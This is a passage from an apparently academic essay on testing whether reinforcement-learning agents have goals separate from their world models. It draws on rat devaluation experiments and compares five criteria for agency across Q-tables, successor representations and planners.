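Few studies have run direct devaluation tests on deep networks, and few have tested recurrent networks that could adapt with their weights fixed. The closest large experiment changed the goal and then trained the agents extensively on the new one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in 8×8 mazes. Twelve agents had one goal each. Another 96 trained for 3 million steps on one goal and then 3 million on a second. Brown and Young used PPO, an actor-critic method, so the "values" they attribute to an agent are preferences inferred from its choices, not action values.

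To measure these preferences, they put each agent in mazes containing two of 24 objects and counted how often it reached each one first, with 100 attempts for each of the 276 possible pairs. They then fitted a single score to each object so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent chooses one object over the other. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. The agents had never had to choose between objects in training, so this consistency gives some support to the view that goals can be ascribed on the basis of behaviour.

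Agents trained on a second goal tended to keep some of the preferences they had learned from the first. An agent trained to seek a red cross and later a black ring, for example, would stay somewhat attracted to red things and crosses. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring learns little about rings, because heading for anything red already earns the reward. Swapping the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

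This persistence differs from a rat's failure to respond to devaluation, because the agent had no chance to learn that its old goal no longer gave reward. The second stage of these mazes contained no object except the new goal, so when the two goals shared no features, the agent never encountered the old one and its attraction to crosses went untested. A better experiment would let the agent reach a few worthless crosses from nearby, then test whether it still travelled through a whole maze to reach one.

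That design would be a real devaluation test, but its results would be harder to interpret for a network than for a table. A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update near the prize can also change values far from it. If the value of moving right from cell 1 fell after practice in cell 4 alone, the network might have computed the consequences of that move, or the shared weights might just have lowered all the values nearby. Experiments with rats suggest a control. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes rats that learned two actions for two different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they preferred the action that had earned the other, though neither action now produced any food. A network whose values had merely fallen across the whole maze would not show such a selective change. The experimenter would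 also have to switch off replay, since many deep Q-networks train on stored past steps.

Some networks from earlier experiments already adapt to easier changes. A goal-conditioned agent changes course as soon as its goal input changes, provided that input can represent the new goal. The Sokoban network finds routes around walls in new levels without changing its weights, but the walls are in its input. Making boxes slide two squares when the agent pushes them would be a harder test, because the effect of a push is stored in the network's weights and isn't part of its input.

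A recurrent network might pass even that test if its activity could retain what it had just seen. It would probably need training on many tasks in which rewards and the connections between states change partway through. The experimenter would also have to test it on a kind of change that was not in its training, because otherwise it could pass by having learned a separate response to each familiar change.

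### From slow adjustment to no goal

An agent that keeps heading for a prize after the prize has become worthless may still have had it as its goal. Research on rats gives several reasons to think so.

The agent may not have learned that the outcome is now worth less to it. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want a sucrose solution. The rats' behaviour doesn't change unless they have already tasted both the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for the outcome. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, where rats that had become less hungry pressed the lever less for pellets only if they had already eaten some in that state.

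An animal can also adjust one action to a change in its goal's value while failing to adjust another. Balleine and colleagues taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. After a single illness, and before tasting sucrose again, the rats performed the second action less but the first as much as ever. Letting them taste sucrose again reduced the first action too. It would be odd to say that, before they tasted it again, they wanted sucrose when they pulled the chain but not when they pressed the lever a second later.

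An animal or agent can have knowledge that doesn't control its behaviour. Nelson cites an experiment in which rats practised an action until devaluing its outcome no longer affected their behaviour. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Evidently, they had still known about the outcome but had been prevented from using that knowledge. Similarly, Letcher and colleagues extracted enough knowledge from the Reacher agent to reach targets that the agent itself could not pursue.

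Practice may also have combined a series of actions into one routine. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes theories in which an animal plans which routine to start and then runs it without evaluating each step. A driver who sets out for the office and takes the usual turn towards a closed road still has the goal of reaching the office.

Failure is still informative. If the corridor agent still walks to the right after its prize has become worthless, then "it wants the prize" is a bad guide to what it will do in that situation. The description works well in the familiar corridor, because an experimenter can put the agent down in any cell and it will take the shortest route to cell 5. The tests show how widely the description applies, but they are less suited to deciding whether the agent wanted anything in the first place.

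Heyes and Dickinson also warn against excusing every failure, because then nothing could count against the claim that a sunflower wants the light. There must be some results that would make us give up such a claim, and further practice is a reasonable way to look for them. A Q-learner that is still learning eventually adjusts, in line with Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, so its slowness looks like a defect in how it pursues reward. A Q-learner with frozen weights and no memory doesn't adjust however much it practises, so its failure can't be excused as slowness.

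## Which criterion gives the right verdict on value-based agents

A Q-learner in the five-cell corridor reaches its prize from every cell and eventually adjusts when the prize or the door changes, yet it fails the disjointness requirement. Anyone who thinks it should count as an agent could repair the test in at least five ways:

- The separate-parts test keeps the disjointness requirement, with rotations as the only permitted maps. It calls a system that passes "factored", and draws no conclusion about agency from a failure.
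- The different-effects test changes either what an outcome is worth or what the actions do, and lets the system learn as it normally would. The system passes if its behaviour becomes right after each change, and the two changes lead to different behaviour in at least one situation.
- The many-goals test gives the system many goals, fits one transition function to its values for half of them, and uses it to predict its values for the other half.
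- The separate-weights test trains one copy of the system on a new reward and another in a changed world, then adds both sets of weight changes to the original. The system passes if the result behaves correctly when both the reward and the world have changed.
- The simple-map test lets the goal and the world model overlap, but subtracts a penalty for every bit it takes to describe the alignment map.

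The table applies these tests to six systems in the corridor. The random network is untrained. The lookup table lists one action for each cell and never changes. The other four can still learn, and the goal-conditioned network has trained with the prize in many places. The verdicts are original analysis based on the definitions, not taken from any published study. A question mark means the verdict is contested.

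| System | Separate parts | Different effects | Many goals | Separate weights | Simple map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | No | No | ? | ? |
| Lookup table of actions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Single-goal Q table | No | Yes | ? | No | ? |
| Successor representation | ? | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
| Goal-conditioned Q network | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Explicit planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

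The planner passes all five tests and the lookup table passes none. The tests give different results for the systems in between, which are the ones that matter here.

### A test for factored agents

On one view of agency, an agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, a capacity to plan and some means of acting, but these don't have to be separate. People sometimes separate them, as when a firm hires consultants to plan for it or a doctor carries out the wishes of a patient in a coma, but such cases show only that separation is possible. Separation may even be a disadvantage, since knowledge developed alongside one goal will often serve that goal better than general knowledge would. The separate-parts test is compatible with this view as long as failing the test doesn't count against agency.

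The successor representation is a contested case because it stores its reward r separately, but its expected visits M still depend on its old goal. If an experimenter replaces its r with that of an agent whose prize is worth twice as much, it computes the right values. If the new r instead puts the prize in cell 1, the values it computes don't favor turning left in cell 3. So it meets the criterion for changes that don't affect the best policy and fails it for others.

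For the goal-conditioned network, the result depends on which layer the experimenter tests. If the goal and the state of the door are both inputs, swapping them at the input only presents a new combination, and any network that can handle new combinations passes. The test is informative only in later layers, where the result depends on what the network learned in training. If the door never changed during training, swapping activations can't test what the network has learned about it.

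The test can also accept too much. Suppose a thermostat has a dial for the temperature and a switch that indicates whether it controls a heater or a cooler. An experimenter can combine the dial setting from one such thermostat with the switch position from another, and the result will always act correctly for that temperature and device. The thermostat has a separate goal, a separate one-bit model of what its action does, and a rule that combines them. If it isn't an agent, then having separate parts isn't sufficient for agency either.

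### What a separate slot adds

A model of other agents' minds gives some evidence of what separating desires from beliefs is good for. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated people walking to 24 places, such as cafés and libraries. Each walker had fixed preferences and sometimes falsely believed that a few of the places were closed. Given part of a walk, the model filled in one slot for the walker's desires and another for the walker's beliefs, then predicted the destination using only those two slots and the walk so far.

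When the researchers removed the belief slot and retrained the model, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full model's. Removing the desire slot lowered accuracy substantially. Beliefs mattered little for prediction because no walker believed that more than five places were closed. But without the belief slot, there was no belief to edit, so nobody could use the model to predict where a walker would go if they thought the library was closed.

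A comparison model learned from the same labels and could also report a walker's beliefs, but it predicted the destination from other activity, so editing its reported beliefs would not change the prediction. An experimenter can likewise extract a world model from an agent that may not use it. Neither the comparison model nor the model it was compared with was consistently better at predicting destinations.

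Having a slot didn't guarantee that edits would work well. Marking the true destination as closed halfway through a walk lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. The effect for familiar walkers was borderline significant once the researchers grouped the data by walker (p = 0.052). Replacing the desires with a preference for another category of place raised that category's probability by roughly 14 to 34 points. When the researchers gave the simulated walker the edited belief and let it choose again, the model's first guess matched the walker's new destination in only 6 to 9% of cases, though its top five guesses included that destination more often than chance.

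Doering and colleagues modelled agents rather than building one, so their result can't show what an agent needs. It does show that a separate slot can add almost nothing to performance while letting us ask a kind of question we couldn't ask without it. This is a good reason to want factored systems, and *Agentic World Modeling* adds that engineers can reuse one world model with many planners. Neither reason helps decide whether a system without such slots is an agent.

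### Testing by different effects

The Q table passes the different-effects test because a locked door and a worthless prize lead to different behaviour in cell 4 once the agent has relearned. The table would fail the test if learning were switched off.

The test's weakness is that its verdict depends on the environment as much as on the agent. In the two-button example, both changes call for the same switch, even in a planner, so the test would reject the planner even though it has all the necessary parts. Experimenters therefore have to use environments where the two changes call for different behaviour.

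The test also counts some systems that few people would call agents. An email filter that learns from its user's corrections passes, because it adjusts both when the user starts wanting newsletters and when spammers change their vocabulary, and it sorts the mail differently in the two cases.

### Testing across many goals

The many-goals test fits a transition function to a system's values for half of the goals, then checks whether it predicts the values for the other half. The second step is needed because almost any table of numbers has a best fit once there are as many goals as states. A transition function fitted to a random network's outputs won't predict its outputs for other goals. Li and colleagues include a similar safeguard in their definition of a world model, with conditions for checking that the model isn't a trivial consequence of the network's data or task.

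The single-goal Q table is contested because it covers only one goal, which leaves no others to hold out for a test. An experimenter who makes the right assumptions can still recover the corridor's layout from the table, but can't check the result against the agent. One could train a new table for each goal and fit one transition function to all of them. The fit would succeed, but only because all the tables came from the same corridor, so it would test the training rather than the agent.

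The successor representation passes if the test concerns information. For moving right from cell 3, it stores one expected visit to cell 4 and 0.9 visits to cell 5. This is exactly what an agent that had just arrived in cell 4 would count, so the move must lead to cell 4. When moves have random outcomes, the same reasoning gives

P = M (I + γMπ)⁻¹,

where Mπ is the expected number of visits when the policy also chooses the first action. No reward appears in this formula. But if the test concerns behaviour, the agent does badly on many new goals until it has learned a new policy. It knows where each move leads and can't make full use of it.

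This test would also fail to count specialists as agents. A chess program that only plays to win has one goal, and it would be strange if that made it less of an agent than a mediocre program with twenty goals.

### Looking in the weights

Interchange interventions can't find a goal that never changes. The separate-weights test is meant to fix this by combining changes in the weights, but the Q table fails this test. Its entry for moving right from cell 3 is 0.9. Doubling the prize adds 0.9 to that entry, and locking the door subtracts 0.9. Adding both changes to the original entry gives 0.9, but the correct value with a doubled prize and a locked door is 0.

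The successor representation gets this case right because doubling the prize changes only r and locking the door changes only M. It is contested because moving the prize to cell 1 also changes M once the agent has learned to walk the other way.

There is no evidence yet for the goal-conditioned network, since the Craftax grafting experiment changed only the rewards. The random network is a contested case because the test begins by training copies of it, so any verdict is about those copies. Measuring only the overlap between the two sets of changed weights could also mislead an experimenter. If each training run changed a random 1% of the weights, the two sets would share only 1% of their members and look separate.

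A looser version of the criterion would accept separation of goals and knowledge in the learning process. Every Q-learner would then pass, even one that has learned nothing, because Q-learning receives the next state and the reward as separate inputs. If the learning process should count, Kenton and colleagues' test of the policy together with its training is better.

### Putting a price on the map

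The question marks in the last column are all there because nobody knows how heavily to penalise complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an earlier debate about probes, which they consider unresolved. Researchers worried that a complex probe might memorise the answers instead of reading them from the network. Some measured how much a probe could memorise, and others plotted its accuracy against its complexity or looked for the probe with the shortest description.

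The penalty has to cover computing time as well as the length of the description, because a short program can perform a lot of computation. A program that solves the Bellman equation takes a few lines. So does one that tries every possible input until it finds the one that produced the observed activity, works out what a planner would do, and searches for activity that makes the network do it. If the map may use the network's weights, something close to the construction in the trivialisation theorem could therefore have a short description, and a random network might meet the criterion.

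The other contested cells also depend on how much computation is required. For the Q table, separating the prize from the door by division takes very little computation, though it doesn't always work. Reading P from a successor representation takes one line of algebra, but writing a new P back into it requires recalculating the expected visits, which is part of the work of planning. Extracting P from a goal-conditioned network takes a short program but many steps.

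Even a very simple map can mislead, as parasite features show. Sutter and colleagues found another example, in which a linear map used whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to control whether the model treated it as positive or negative. They suggest moving inputs to many points across the plane that a map has found and recording the outputs. For a real feature, whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs before being moved, which was not true of the parasite features.

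One can also avoid learning the map. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes its maps beforehand, so a flexible search has nothing to exploit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation by comparing relations, the child should also manage when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, a goal variable found in mazes with keys should still predict what the agent does when the prize is a gem. Requiring such predictions seems a better restriction than a bare penalty, because nobody has to decide how large the penalty should be. It is also compatible with disjointness, so both can be required.

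### Which error costs more

If people treat the separate-parts test as a test of agency, it can miss systems that pursue outcomes competently, such as the Q-learner. The different-effects test wrongly classifies email filters as agents. How much each mistake matters depends on what the verdict is used for.

When an organisation screens systems for ones that might pursue an outcome against its wishes, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 networks are competent pursuers. A generous test flags 19 of them and 98 other networks, while a strict test flags 10 of them and 10 others. The generous test finds nine more pursuers but leads to 88 more needless inspections, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about ten needless inspections. The generous test would have to be the different-effects test or something like it, because a network can be competent and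 dangerous even when its goal and knowledge are thoroughly mixed.

The strict test is the right one for an engineer who wants to edit a system's goal, because the more serious mistake for them is to find a separate goal where there is none. The edit might change what the system believes, or it might produce the intended behavior through something other than a goal and fail in the next situation. The test correctly rejects the Q table, since nobody can edit its goal without also changing its knowledge of the world.

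False positives are also worse in research on what training produces. If random networks pass a test for agency, researchers can't use it to show that training produces agents. And when the verdict affects who is responsible for some harm, calling too many things agents could take blame away from the people who built them.

Whether a system is an agent does not depend on the user's purpose: the Q-learner in the corridor behaves the same way whoever is asking. Much of the trouble with the disjointness requirement comes from treating an answer to whether a system has a goal the user can edit as an answer to whether it is an agent. Of the five criteria, the different-effects test, applied in varied environments, is the best for deciding whether a system is an agent. The many-goals test adds further evidence where a system accepts goals.

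### An experiment that could decide

Having separate parts for goals and knowledge of the world may still be what makes an agent flexible, in which case failing the separate-parts test would at least be a warning that the agent may be inflexible. An experiment could test this by training networks on increasing numbers of goals, measuring how much their goal and world subspaces overlap, and checking whether the overlap predicts their success on revaluation tests.

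*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) provides a precedent outside reinforcement learning. It trained networks on noisy observations of a hidden point, and each task was to determine which side of a line the point was on. The paper proves that a network that performs these tasks optimally must encode the point's position if there are at least as many tasks as coordinates and the lines differ enough in direction. With many more tasks than coordinates, the coordinates should be encoded in perpendicular directions. In the paper's recurrent networks, the angle between the two coordinates' directions approached 90 degrees as tasks were added, and transformers needed fewer tasks. When the directions were closer to perpendicular, a simple decoder also worked better in regions it had not been trained on.

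Both coordinates in that study are facts about the world, though, not goals. The networks also answered every question at once. Networks that handle one task at a time typically don't separate the coordinates, and Vafidis and colleagues think this difference explains why. A goal-conditioned agent pursues one goal at a time, so it may separate less.

The proposed experiment would use Q-networks that act on their own values, since the dispute is about these networks. They would navigate a small maze in which different doors are open in each episode, and their input would show both the doors and the goal. One could train ten networks for each of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 goals, all for the same total number of steps. A network trained on a single goal has no goal subspace in its activations, so it would need the separate-weights test instead.

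For each network, the experimenter would find a k-dimensional subspace in which swaps change the goal and another in which swaps change the doors, and test both on mazes left out of the search. The two searches have to be independent, because a single rotation that assigns different coordinates to each variable would make the overlap zero by construction. The score is

overlap = ‖U_Gᵀ U_W‖² / k,

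where the columns of U_G and U_W are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of 8 dimensions in a layer 256 wide would score about 0.03. The two-button tables would score 1, because changing the goal and changing the wiring move their values along the same line.

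*The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a suitable revaluation test to measure whether artificial agents behave as if they had a model. In the version that *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes, an agent learns that one exit gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. It then gets experience only near the first exit, where the reward is now 1. The experimenters freeze its weights, start it elsewhere, and see whether it heads for the second exit. The original measure counted how much extra training an agent needed across the whole environment. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that most reinforcement-learning methods can adapt under those conditions, whether or not they use a model. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adds a version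 in which the transitions change too, which supplies the other half of the test. As in any devaluation test on a network, replay would have to be off, and a second, unchanged pair of exits would serve as a control.

The main difficulty is that more goals could improve revaluation and reduce overlap without one causing the other. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), networks trained on 20 or 25 tasks formed separate representations when they solved every task perfectly, as three of five did with 20 tasks and two of five with 25. With fewer than 20 tasks, no network solved every task perfectly, so the effect of having few tasks is hard to tell from the effect of learning them badly. The comparison should therefore be between networks with the same number of goals and similar returns.

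If networks with less overlap still do better in that comparison, defenders of separate parts have good evidence that layout matters for flexibility. If the number of goals predicts success and overlap adds nothing to the prediction, then a network can become flexible while its goal and its knowledge stay merged, and a disjointness test measures only the network's layout. A further set of networks could settle whether overlap affects flexibility or flexibility affects overlap. The experimenter would keep the number of goals fixed, add a training term that raises overlap in some networks and lowers it in others, and see whether revaluation changes as well.
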